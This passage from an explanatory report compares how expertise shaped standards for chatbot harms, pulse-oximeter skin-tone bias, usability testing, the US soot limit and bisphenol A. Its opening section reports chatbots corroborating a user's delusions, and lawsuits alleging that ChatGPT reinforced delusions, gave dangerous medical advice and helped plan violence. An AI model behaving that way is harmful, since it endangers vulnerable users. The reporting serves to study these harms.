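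*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (June 2026) was one of the first case reports to include what the chatbot wrote. The patient asked it to help him make sense of a psychedelic experience, and it described his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. He had also taken drugs and slept badly, so it is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

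Research on the subject was still thin three years after Østergaard's warning. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, included seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

Governments began suing over chatbot harms before researchers had measured how often those harms occur. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first US state to do so, and British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI, which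 had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, replied that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the suits as part of a longer campaign by the states that began with social media.

Psychiatrists, psychologists and patients' families did most to raise the alarm about AI and delusions, and lawyers and journalists brought the issue to the public. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from psychiatry and psychology departments and from an advisory board of people with lived experience of mental illness. Computer scientists joined later, mainly to test how models respond to delusional users.

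OpenAI has published the closest figures to a rate of harm. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been ill or suicidal without ChatGPT, so the figures measure how many people in crisis use it, not how many it harmed. Health agencies count suicides, but death certificates have no field for recording whether the person had been talking to a chatbot.

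### What child-safety expertise adds

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, built a testing framework from two incident databases and five guidelines, which came from the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations. Kong drew six categories of risk from the guidelines: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. Kong then checked 90 incidents involving children to see what the guidelines had missed. Most fitted the existing categories, perhaps because the press mainly reports extreme cases that experts already worry about.

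The framework's first test was about education, which other safety tests had mostly not covered. A language model wrote 65 unsafe requests based on 13 real incidents, and Kong added 65 safe ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's software for filtering dangerous requests, caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe requests. For example, all three let through a request for the answers to science questions before an exam.

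This result reflects which harms Meta included more than how well the filter works. Llama Guard 3 has categories for crimes, weapons, sexual content and elections, but none for cheating. The guidelines therefore exposed a gap that a tester using Meta's own list would have missed. The guidelines were less helpful for deciding which harms mattered most within education. Of the 65 unsafe requests, 37 involved cheating and only 12 involved a loss of critical thinking, because the press writes more about cheating. A teacher might have reversed those numbers. Kong consulted no experts directly, and recommends involving educators in future.

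According to Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, more than 30 experts helped develop the child-safety benchmark KORA, and the 32 models tested failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average. A language model plays the child in the test conversations. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that these conversations are too short to detect an attachment that builds over weeks.

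Even with so many experts, KORA has no indicator for a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 sets of safety categories, including those of KORA, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Of the 144 categories clear enough to classify, 104 concern what a model writes, 25 what a user intends, and 15 the user's own situation. None of those 15 covers a child's disclosure of this kind. KORA has a category for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition deals with what the model must not say.

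Egal and Taskin then tried five kinds of disclosure on six popular chatbots. In one, a child mentions violence at home while asking for help with homework. Specialists in interviewing children recommend an open question that doesn't suggest an answer, but none of the 30 replies contained one. All six chatbots recognised the danger when a child openly described the abuse of a friend. The two researchers give their university but not their disciplines. The expertise behind their standard for a good reply came from published research on interviewing children.

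A category for such disclosures would be hard to use. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and software that caught every real case would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. Egal and Taskin therefore want companies to measure and report how their chatbots respond, and don't propose a detector.

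## Medical device standards: pulse oximeters and human factors

Medical devices have a long enough history to show what a standards committee does once specialists have measured a harm well. Most harms from chatbots are too new for that. In 2005, anaesthetists showed that pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen, can read too high on people with dark skin. The international standard for these devices did not require manufacturers to measure that difference until April 2026.

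### How an oximeter works and how manufacturers test it

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it holds oxygen. An oximeter shines both through the finger and measures how much of each comes out. Skin, bone and veins absorb a fairly steady amount, but arteries swell with every heartbeat, so part of the signal pulses. The device compares the two colours using this ratio:

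R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

Manufacturers work out how R relates to blood oxygen by experiment, because physics alone doesn't give a reliable formula. They give healthy volunteers less and less oxygen to breathe, draw arterial blood at each level, and record R next to the true saturation, which is the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The curve that fits these points goes into the device's software. Skin pigment still affects R, although in theory it should cancel out because it doesn't pulse. A curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers may therefore be wrong for people with darker skin.

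To check accuracy, manufacturers run a similar experiment on other volunteers. A laboratory analyser measures the saturation of their arterial blood (SaO2), the oximeter estimates it (SpO2), and the testers combine the differences into one number, the accuracy root mean square or Arms:

Arms = √[ sum of (SpO2 − SaO2)² ÷ number of paired measurements ]

Squaring the errors stops high and low readings from cancelling out. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero, about 95% of readings fall within twice the Arms of the true value. APSF, a US foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, quotes a warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a reading of 90% generally means a true saturation between 86% and 94%, which is the range an Arms of 2 percentage points would give.

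### How a biased device can pass

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten volunteers with a range of skin tones, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. It also recommended an Arms of no more than 3 points for an ordinary finger sensor. The 2017 edition of the international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, allowed 4 points. Neither document set a separate limit for people with dark skin.

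Suppose a manufacturer tests eight light-skinned and two dark-skinned volunteers, taking 20 measurements from each. The readings have a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups, but on average they are correct on light skin and 3 points too high on dark skin. Each group's Arms squared equals its average error squared plus its standard deviation squared.

| Group | Measurements | Average error | Arms | Within 3 points? |
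|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 160 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Dark skin | 40 | +3.0 | 3.6 | No |
| Everyone | 200 | +0.6 | 2.4 | Yes |

Under the 2013 guidance, only the figure in the last row counted in judging whether the device was accurate enough. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would not have solved the problem by itself. Even if they made up half of the volunteers, this device would still pass, with an Arms of 2.9. Solving the problem also requires calculating the error for each group and limiting the difference between groups.

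### What anaesthetists had already published

Reports of oximeters performing badly on darker skin go back nearly 40 years, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The best early measurements came from anaesthetists at the University of California, San Francisco. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested three oximeters on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin. When the true saturation was between 60% and 70%, the devices overestimated it by 3.56 points on dark skin and 0.37 on light skin.

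This gap ranged from 2.35 points for the Nonin model to 4.30 for the Nellcor. The Nellcor showed a significant difference at every saturation tested, while the Nonin did so only below 70%. Manufacturers could therefore have learned from comparing their designs.

Two years later the same team tested 36 volunteers with different types of sensor. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007) reports that readings from different instruments could differ by up to 10 points on the same dark-skinned person at low saturation. Disposable adhesive sensors showed more bias than clips. The team considered the bias clinically important below 80% saturation and asked for studies in patients.

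How doctors use the reading helps explain why this caused little alarm at the time. A patient at 65% is in serious danger, and a doctor who sees 69% instead will still treat them. A 3-point error matters more around 90%, where doctors decide whether someone needs oxygen or a hospital bed, but the laboratory studies found smaller differences there.

### Who sat on the committee

Public documents don't name the members of the committee that wrote the oximeter standard. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the current edition, credits a subcommittee on respiratory devices within ISO's committee on anaesthetic and respiratory equipment, and an IEC subcommittee on medical equipment. DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* adds that the two subcommittees share a working group on oximeters, and that a German national committee on anaesthesia and artificial respiration follows the work.

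These names give only the committees' subject. A committee on anaesthetic equipment could consist mainly of engineers who work for manufacturers. It probably included some anaesthetists, but it is unknown how many, or whether any had studied skin tone.

The case is better evidence of what the standards committee and the FDA knew than of who took part in their decisions. The 2005 study appeared in *Anesthesiology*, one of the specialty's main journals, and a committee on anaesthetic equipment is unlikely to have missed it. The FDA certainly knew about the problem by 2013, when it recommended including dark-skinned volunteers. Missing expertise therefore can't explain why neither body required a separate result for those volunteers. If anaesthetists did take part, their presence was not enough to secure that requirement.

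### The hospital study of 2020

In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of hospital patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They selected oximeter readings from 92% to 96%, which usually reassure a doctor, and checked how often an arterial blood sample showed a true saturation below 88%. The table's results come from a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), and its sample sizes come from HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021).

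| Group of patients | White patients | Black patients | Low oxygen missed, White | Low oxygen missed, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, January to July 2020 | 1,333 | 276 | 4% | 12% |
| Several hospitals, 2014 to 2015 | 7,342 | 1,050 | 6% | 17% |

The percentages are shares of measurements, not of patients, and one patient could contribute several. Hospitals had already stored both numbers, so the researchers didn't need a new instrument. The larger dataset was five years old, so someone could have done the analysis well before the pandemic.

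The Michigan doctors checked their own records partly because of an essay on oximeters and skin colour that Amy Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at MIT, had published in *Boston Review* that August. A committee made up only of anaesthetists would not have included someone with her training.

The study has weaknesses that a laboratory test avoids. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) notes that in such studies the blood sample and the reading may be taken at slightly different moments, and that self-reported race is a rough substitute for skin colour. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices, criticises Sjoding and colleagues for pooling devices from several manufacturers, since an accurate device could be blamed for another's errors. It also cites a study of COVID-19 patients in which oximeters read 5.8 percentage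 points too high for Asian patients, 3.9 for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients, at true saturations of 85% to 89%.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill than in intensive care (*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*). The error can also distort other diagnoses. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a sleep study in which scoring based on oxygen readings detected about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones, which could make Black patients' sleep apnoea look milder than it is.

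ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, a wrong oximeter reading causes harm only if a doctor relies on it and withholds treatment, and the patient ends up worse off as a result. Researchers have measured the device's error much better than the injuries it causes. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients whose low oxygen goes unnoticed have worse outcomes, but that the evidence was insufficient for firm conclusions about how far this differs by race.

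### What changed after 2020

APSF reports that three US senators asked the FDA in January 2021 to review the accuracy of oximeters across racial groups. The FDA issued a safety notice less than four weeks later. According to DIN, work on the new ISO edition began in February 2022. The FDA's outside advisers met that November and recommended a standard way to assess skin tone and a stricter limit on Arms.

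The FDA published new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. The table compares its main recommendations with those from 2013.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | Two or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| How to judge skin tone | No set scale | A chart of ten shades and a colour meter |
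| Overall Arms, finger clip | No more than 3 points | Below 3 points |
| Difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | Below 3.5 points at saturations of 70% to 85%; below 1.5 points above 85% |

The last row deals with the problem in the worked example. A 3-point difference would fail at saturations above 85%, where it is most likely to change a doctor's decision, but could pass at lower ones. Manufacturers would also have to show that the difference was below the limit after allowing for chance, which is why the FDA wants so many more volunteers.

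ISO published the third edition of its standard on 10 April 2026, before the FDA had finished its own work. The new edition raises the required number and diversity of volunteers, lowers the maximum Arms, and requires manufacturers to calculate how much the average error depends on skin pigment. Its introduction attributes the revision to changes in related electrical standards and doesn't mention the hospital studies. The timing suggests that those studies influenced the revision, but it might have happened anyway.

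The FDA has not yet finalized its draft oximeter guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only among documents "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a second-tier priority for the year to September 2027, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources permit. The 2013 guidance remains in place until the new one is final.

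Even a final version would not be binding. Sleep Review reports that researchers led from Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Before the 2013 guidance, which included a recommendation experts had asked for, only 4.1% of summaries contained any of these terms. The share since 2016 is 25%. Some manufacturers may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it in the summary, so the share of devices tested on them is probably higher.

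Older devices are also a problem because hospitals will keep using them for years. According to Undark (2025), the FDA expects some to meet the new criteria without major changes. It proposed to review manufacturers' data on these within 30 days and publish a list of devices that pass. Some researchers who study skin tone and oximeters feared they would lose their funding because of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes. Medical Brief reports that doctors welcomed the draft but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the FDA refined it.

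Manufacturers may now have a commercial reason to measure how skin tone affects oximeter readings. Medtronic, which owns the Nellcor brand, promotes a newly cleared system as more reliable across skin tones. This is the company's own claim, but it suggests that hospitals have started to ask about the problem.

Between 2005 and 2020 the discipline, the method and the basic finding were available, but there was no requirement to report results by skin tone, no data from patients, and no one with the power to insist on them. The pandemic, the attention to racial inequality in 2020 and a paper in a leading journal came within months of one another, so it is impossible to say which made the most difference.

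### How use error came to be measured

A device can also hurt people when it works as designed. Human factors specialists have studied this since the 1940s, when psychologists working with the US military found that some pilots crashed because they confused controls that looked and felt alike. Changing the shape of the controls helped more than telling pilots to be careful.

Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, took a similar approach to anaesthesia. In 1978, he and his colleagues reported on 359 preventable incidents collected by interviewing staff. Human error, such as mixing up syringes or letting a breathing tube come loose, played a part in 82% of them, and outright equipment failure accounted for 14%. Testing whether the equipment worked would have missed most of these incidents.

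These specialists gained influence partly because the law changed. A 1990 US act gave the FDA authority over how companies design devices, and from 1996 the agency's rules required manufacturers to check that a design met users' needs. Human factors engineers, psychologists and clinicians wrote early standards for the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US body. Their approach influenced IEC 62366, the international standard on usability, first published in 2007.

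IEC 62366 provided an indicator for the harm, called use error, which is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The manufacturer first describes who will use the device and where, then works out which mistakes could hurt someone. Its staff watch people use early versions, fix what goes wrong, and test the finished design with realistic tasks, such as a nurse setting up a drug pump while an alarm sounds. Like the AI management standards, IEC 62366 sets no maximum error rate, but a manufacturer can't complete the process without observing users.

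The FDA's 2016 guidance on usability recommends at least 15 people from each main group of users in the final test. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, a test of 15 has a 79% chance of catching it, since 1 − 0.9^15 is 0.79. If only one user in 100 would make it, the chance is 14%. Testers look closely at why each person hesitated or went wrong, because the number of errors in such a small group means little.

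The evidence that all this made devices safer is mixed. In a laboratory experiment, researchers in Toronto redesigned the controls of a pump that gives patients painkillers, and nurses made fewer programming errors with the new version. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the evidence about injuries is much weaker. From 2005 to 2009, when usability standards already existed, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps and linked many of them to poor design. Anaesthesia has become far safer since the 1970s, but hospitals also gained better drugs, better training and pulse oximeters over the same period, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from IEC 62366.

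Usability tests would not have revealed the bias in oximeters either. The FDA's 2025 draft recommends them for devices sold directly to the public and for sensors with an unusual design or position. They can show that someone has put the sensor on badly or misunderstood the instructions. But a nurse who uses the oximeter correctly can still get a reading that is too high, with no sign of the error on the screen. Anaesthetists found the bias using blood samples, while human factors specialists found use errors by watching people work, and neither group's standard method would have uncovered both problems.

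### What carries over to AI

AI testers could use nearly the same arithmetic as the oximeter rules. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 2% of adults and 20% of teenagers in a test. If teenagers make up a tenth of the sample, the overall rate is 3.8%, which may look acceptable. A standard could require enough teenagers in the sample, a separate result for them and a limit on the gap between teenagers and adults. It could also follow IEC 62366 and require developers to watch people use a product, even if the committee can't agree on a pass mark.

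The rest of the system is harder to copy. An oximeter has one intended use, and testers can check its readings against an arterial blood sample. People use the same chatbot to write code, revise for exams and talk about suicide, and most of the harms that worry psychologists have no equivalent of the blood sample. Developers also update chatbots far more often than manufacturers redesign an oximeter.

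Intended use also determines whether a product has a regulator. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could therefore need FDA clearance, while a general assistant could have the same conversation without it. The FDA's list of planned guidance for fiscal 2026 included clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, and Taylor reports that advice on generative AI is a top priority for fiscal 2027. This guidance may not cover general assistants, which many people use for support.

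Incident reporting can also miss harms that people don't notice. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and AI developers have no equally broad duty. But a nurse who sees a normal reading has no reason to report it, and the bias in oximeters came to public attention only when doctors compared two sets of hospital records. A user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may not report it either. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to comparing hospital records would be linking usage data to health records, which would require companies to cooperate and users to consent.

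## Environmental standards: air pollution and bisphenol A

In October 2019, two groups of scientists advised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on whether its limit for soot was strict enough. Both read the same draft assessment and applied the same law, but the group with several epidemiologists gave different advice from the group with none. This case is a better test of whether a committee's makeup matters than the pulse oximeter standard, because public documents don't show who wrote that standard.

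### How the US sets its limit for soot

Fine particles, or PM2.5, measure at most 2.5 micrometres across, about one-thirtieth the width of a human hair. People who breathe more of them have more heart and lung disease and tend to die earlier. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA administrator to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and to review it every five years. The administrator may not consider cost when setting the limit.

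EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) describes how the agency has changed both which particles it measures and how much it allows. The table shows the main annual limits.

| Year | Particles measured | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All suspended particles, up to about 25 to 45 micrometres | 75 |
| 1987 | Up to 10 micrometres | 50 |
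| 1997 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 15 |
| 2012 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 12 |
| 2020 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 12 (kept) |
| 2024 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 9 |

The EPA added fine particles in 1997 because researchers had found serious illness in places that already met the limits for larger ones. Epidemiologists thus helped create the indicator, and by 2018 nobody was proposing to drop it. The later dispute was about the threshold, the last of the four stages of measurement.

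The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the EPA administrator. By law, its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency, but the law doesn't require an epidemiologist. The administrator can reject the committee's advice but has to explain why, and courts give that advice a lot of weight. A lawyer writing for Mondaq has called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court, and suggests that this is why people now fight politically over who sits on it.

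The committee's seven members can't cover all the science on a pollutant, so for about four decades the EPA added a panel of specialists for each review. The committee still approved the final advice.

### The dismissal of the specialist panel

The EPA formed the CASAC Particulate Matter Review Panel in 2015 and dismissed it by press release on 10 October 2018. Five days later, the agency published the 1,881-page draft that the panel would have reviewed. Fifteen of the dismissed experts described the effects of the dismissal in *CASAC Review of EPA’s Integrated Science Assessment (ISA) for Particulate Matter* (2018).

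Their letter quotes the EPA's own lists of disciplines. In 2015, the agency had looked for experts in epidemiology, biostatistics, toxicology, controlled experiments on people, exposure modelling, risk assessment, atmospheric chemistry and several other fields. In November 2018, it credited the remaining seven members with expertise in toxicology, engineering, medicine, ecology and atmospheric science, but not epidemiology or biostatistics. The letter writers had lost their positions and had reason to stress the gaps, but the journalist Chemnick also reported, in *EPA Panel Tasked With Reviewing Soot Standard Lacks Key Expert*, that the committee lacked expertise in epidemiology, which had produced most of the evidence that soot harms people.

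Epidemiology matters so much for air pollution because researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to dirty air for 20 years. They can run short experiments on people and longer ones on animals, but to learn whether ordinary city air shortens lives, they have to compare populations.

The committee noticed the problem and asked in April 2019 for the panel to be restored or a similar one appointed. The administrator, Andrew Wheeler, appointed 12 consultants instead. EPA's *Administrator Wheeler Announces New CASAC Member, Pool of NAAQS Subject Matter Experts* (2019) lists their employers, including universities, consultancies and a power company, but not their disciplines. According to *EPA study rebuked in escalating clash over soot standards* (Reilly, 2019), Mark Frampton, the committee's physician, wrote that the consultants had too little expertise in the epidemiology of air pollution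 and that restrictions on communicating with them prevented open discussion.

### What the two groups recommended

The dismissed experts met again on 10 October 2019, exactly a year after their dismissal, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Twenty of them agreed on their advice, which Goldman published on the group's website in *The Experts Have Spoken* (2019). The official committee met later that month and voted four to two to keep the annual limit of 12. In its final letter to Wheeler that December, the committee said it had not reached consensus.

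| Advisers | Annual limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Official committee, 2019 | Divided; four of six had voted to keep 12 | Keep 35 |
| Reconvened panel, 2019 | 8 to 10 | 25 to 30 |
| New official committee, before the 2024 rule | All for lowering it: a majority for 8 to 10, a minority for 10 to 11 | A majority for 25 to 30 |

Members of the official committee who wanted to keep the limit at 12 accepted that people in more polluted places die earlier, but argued that other factors could explain this. The chair, Tony Cox, gave temperature as an example. They also argued that studies of places with falling pollution had not clearly found fewer deaths. According to the American Thoracic Society's *Members of EPA CASAC Question Morbidity Impacts of Air Pollution* (2019), Cox accepted an "association" but not "manipulative causation", which would mean that reducing pollution reduces deaths.

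The members who wanted a lower limit replied that researchers had found the association in different places, periods and populations, and with different statistical methods. Some studies still found it after leaving out everyone exposed to more than 12 micrograms. These members thought confounding was highly unlikely to explain all these findings, especially since experiments on people and animals had shown how particles could cause such damage.

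An epidemiologist could hold either of these scientific positions. But a committee without an epidemiologist had nobody who worked with these studies every day and could judge how well they had accounted for temperature.

### The decision to keep 12

In December 2020 Wheeler kept the limit. He was most confident in harms supported by both experiments and epidemiology, but the experiments had used higher concentrations than people normally breathe in areas that meet the limit. He also pointed out that concentrations in the main epidemiological studies averaged 13.5, above the limit of 12. That average gives little weight to the studies of cleaner air, which were the ones that could show whether 12 was low enough.

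The demand for experiments at low concentrations is very hard to meet. At those levels the extra risk to each person is small and may take decades to appear, so an experiment would have to follow a huge number of volunteers for most of their lives. An epidemiologist on the committee could have objected, but Wheeler's way of weighing the evidence would still have discounted the epidemiologist's studies.

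The agency's staff had concluded in their draft that the limit was too weak. They estimated that in 47 urban areas, air just meeting the existing limits would still cause about 16,000 to 17,000 deaths a year from one kind of heart disease. They also estimated that a limit of 9 would cut the risk from fine particles by 21% to 27%. If the same percentages apply to those deaths, the lower limit would prevent roughly 3,400 to 4,600 of them each year. Wheeler gave the estimates little weight because they relied on the epidemiology he doubted.

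### From 12 to 9

After President Biden took office in January 2021, the EPA dismissed the committee and appointed a new one that included two of the previous members, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The new committee's chair, Lianne Sheppard, was a biostatistician who had served on the dismissed panel, and another member, Michelle Bell, was an epidemiologist of air pollution. The agency also appointed a new specialist panel on particles, according to the EPA (2024) rule.

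All seven members of the new committee wanted to lower the annual limit. The majority recommended a range of 8 to 10, the same range the dismissed experts had recommended in 2019. The administrator chose 9 but left the 24-hour limit at 35, against the majority's advice.

The epidemiologists may not explain all of the change, because the administration and the evidence changed too. The 2019 science assessment covered studies published up to the end of 2017, and the agency then added newer ones. In its summary of the decision, EPA (2024) cites studies in which deaths fell after pollution declined in areas already below 12 µg/m³. These studies answer one of the main objections from 2019, so some members of the old committee might have changed their minds as well.

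Comparing the two groups of October 2019 avoids most of these problems, because they worked at the same time and from the same draft. But they differed in more than discipline. One was advising the administration that had dismissed it, and a campaign group hosted it. Cox had done work for the American Petroleum Institute, though he said only facts and data determined his conclusions. The EPA had also changed its rules in 2017 to exclude scientists who held its research grants and to favour state officials. Many air pollution epidemiologists are academics who depend on such grants, so this rule about affiliation probably reduced the committee's expertise in epidemiology.

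Frampton was a professor of medicine, not an epidemiologist, yet he thought the evidence could support a limit as low as 8. The agency's staff also wanted a stricter limit. The absence of epidemiologists therefore can't fully explain the result, because people inside the process had already made the epidemiologists' case to the administrator, who rejected it.

The committee's composition probably mattered most because it gave Wheeler a divided recommendation. If the committee had agreed on a lower limit, he would have had to explain in writing why he disagreed, and a court could have examined his reasons. If so, the experts' absence made an unpopular decision easier to defend but may not have caused it.

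### The limit under the second Trump administration

The pattern has since partly repeated. The Trump administration dismissed the committee in early 2025, and EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) named seven replacements in March 2026, with Cox back as chair. None is an academic researcher and two work for industrial companies, according to Reilly and Guillén (2026) in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*. An ophthalmologist fills the physician's seat. Joselow (2026) reports in *Eye Doctor Named to Air Pollution Advisory Board Draws Pushback* that for 50 years the seat had gone to lung specialists, cardiologists and others who studied the effects of air pollution.

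This time, the limit has stayed the same despite the change of committee. In November 2025, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own 2024 rule, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and should have considered costs. The court refused on 26 June 2026 and upheld the limit of 9 (FindLaw, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*). According to Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the decision was unanimous and prevented the agency from repealing the rule without following the normal procedure.

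Enforcement is behind schedule. In July, another court found that the EPA had broken the law by failing to name the areas that exceed the new limit (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). The agency now has until 6 February 2027 to name them, according to the Center for Biological Diversity (2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*). In late August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the limit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*). They say the EPA did not carry out a thorough scientific review (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

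### Bisphenol A: two ways to test a chemical

The soot dispute was largely about who advised the agency. Experts of both kinds had studied bisphenol A (BPA) for years, but they disagreed about whose studies should count.

Manufacturers have used BPA to make hard plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. In a survey from 2003 and 2004, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found it in the urine of about 93% of Americans aged six and over. Regulators express the safe amount as a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

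Regulatory toxicologists usually give groups of animals different doses, find the lowest dose that does harm or the highest that does none, and divide it by a safety factor. In 1988, the EPA took a BPA dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which had reduced the animals' weight, and divided it by 1,000 to get 50 micrograms per kilogram per day. The method assumes that a chemical's effects shrink as the dose falls. Endocrinologists, who study hormones, doubt this because the body responds to hormones at tiny concentrations and can shut down its response at higher ones.

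| | Regulatory toxicologists tend to think | Endocrinologists tend to think |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | High doses reveal the harm, and lower doses do less | A low dose may have an effect that a higher one does not |
| Timing | Tests should cover long exposure | Brief exposure in the womb may matter most |
| Endpoint | Tumours, organ damage, organ weight, fertility | Also subtle changes in tissue, behaviour or the immune system |
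| Studies to trust | Large ones that follow official test guidelines | Also smaller academic ones with more sensitive methods |

Suppose a chemical harms rats at 5 micrograms but not at 500 or 5,000. A toxicologist who tests only the two higher doses will conclude that it is safe and calculate a limit that may well allow 5 micrograms. One who tests all three may attribute the harm at 5 to chance, because the effect did not increase with the dose.

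The last row of the table has had the most practical effect. Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules on record-keeping and quality control that US regulators introduced in the 1970s after discovering fraud in commercial laboratories. University scientists seldom follow the rules because doing so is expensive. When the FDA assessed BPA in 2008, it relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed them, and its outside advisers criticised it for setting aside so many other studies. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* that a laboratory can follow the rules and keep proper records while using a test that cannot detect the harm.

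In BPA research, commercial interest is hard to separate from discipline. *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A Shows the Need for a New Risk Assessment* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) reports that 94 of 104 government-funded animal studies of low doses found significant effects, compared with none of 11 industry-funded studies. Companies may have chosen insensitive tests, but academics also find it easier to publish positive results than negative ones. Vom Saal and Hughes were both prominent critics of BPA.

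### One set of rats, two conclusions

In 2012, US agencies began CLARITY-BPA, a joint study intended to settle the matter. It combined a large guideline study at an FDA laboratory with work by 14 academic groups, which received animals or tissue from the same experiment. The groups did not know which samples came from exposed rats until they had submitted their data. Doses ranged from 2.5 micrograms per kilogram per day, a twentieth of the amount the EPA had considered safe, to 25,000. Some rats received BPA for up to two years and others only until weaning.

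The FDA's scientists reported in 2018 that BPA had minimal effects at low doses. Several of the academic groups reported changes in the brain, prostate, ovary and mammary gland at the lowest dose.

Sharing the animals was not enough to produce agreement. Among female rats that received BPA only until weaning, those on the lowest dose developed significantly more mammary tumours than the unexposed group, but those on higher doses did not. The government scientists doubted that BPA was responsible because the tumours did not increase with the dose. They had also made many comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about five in every 100 will look significant by chance. Endocrinologists said an effect at only the lowest dose was the pattern they would expect from a hormone. They also criticised the use of a rat strain that responds weakly to oestrogen and the stressful daily feeding by tube.

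The study brought the two disciplines together and gave both better data. But they did not agree in advance on which result would count as harm, so each side could interpret the tumours by its own rules.

### Europe's 20,000-fold cut

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) changed its tolerable intake for BPA far more than the US did. In 2015, it set a temporary value of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day while it waited for results from CLARITY-BPA. In *Re-evaluation of the Risks to Public Health Related to the Presence of Bisphenol A (BPA) in Foodstuffs* (2023), EFSA replaced this with 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower.

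| | 2015 | 2023 |
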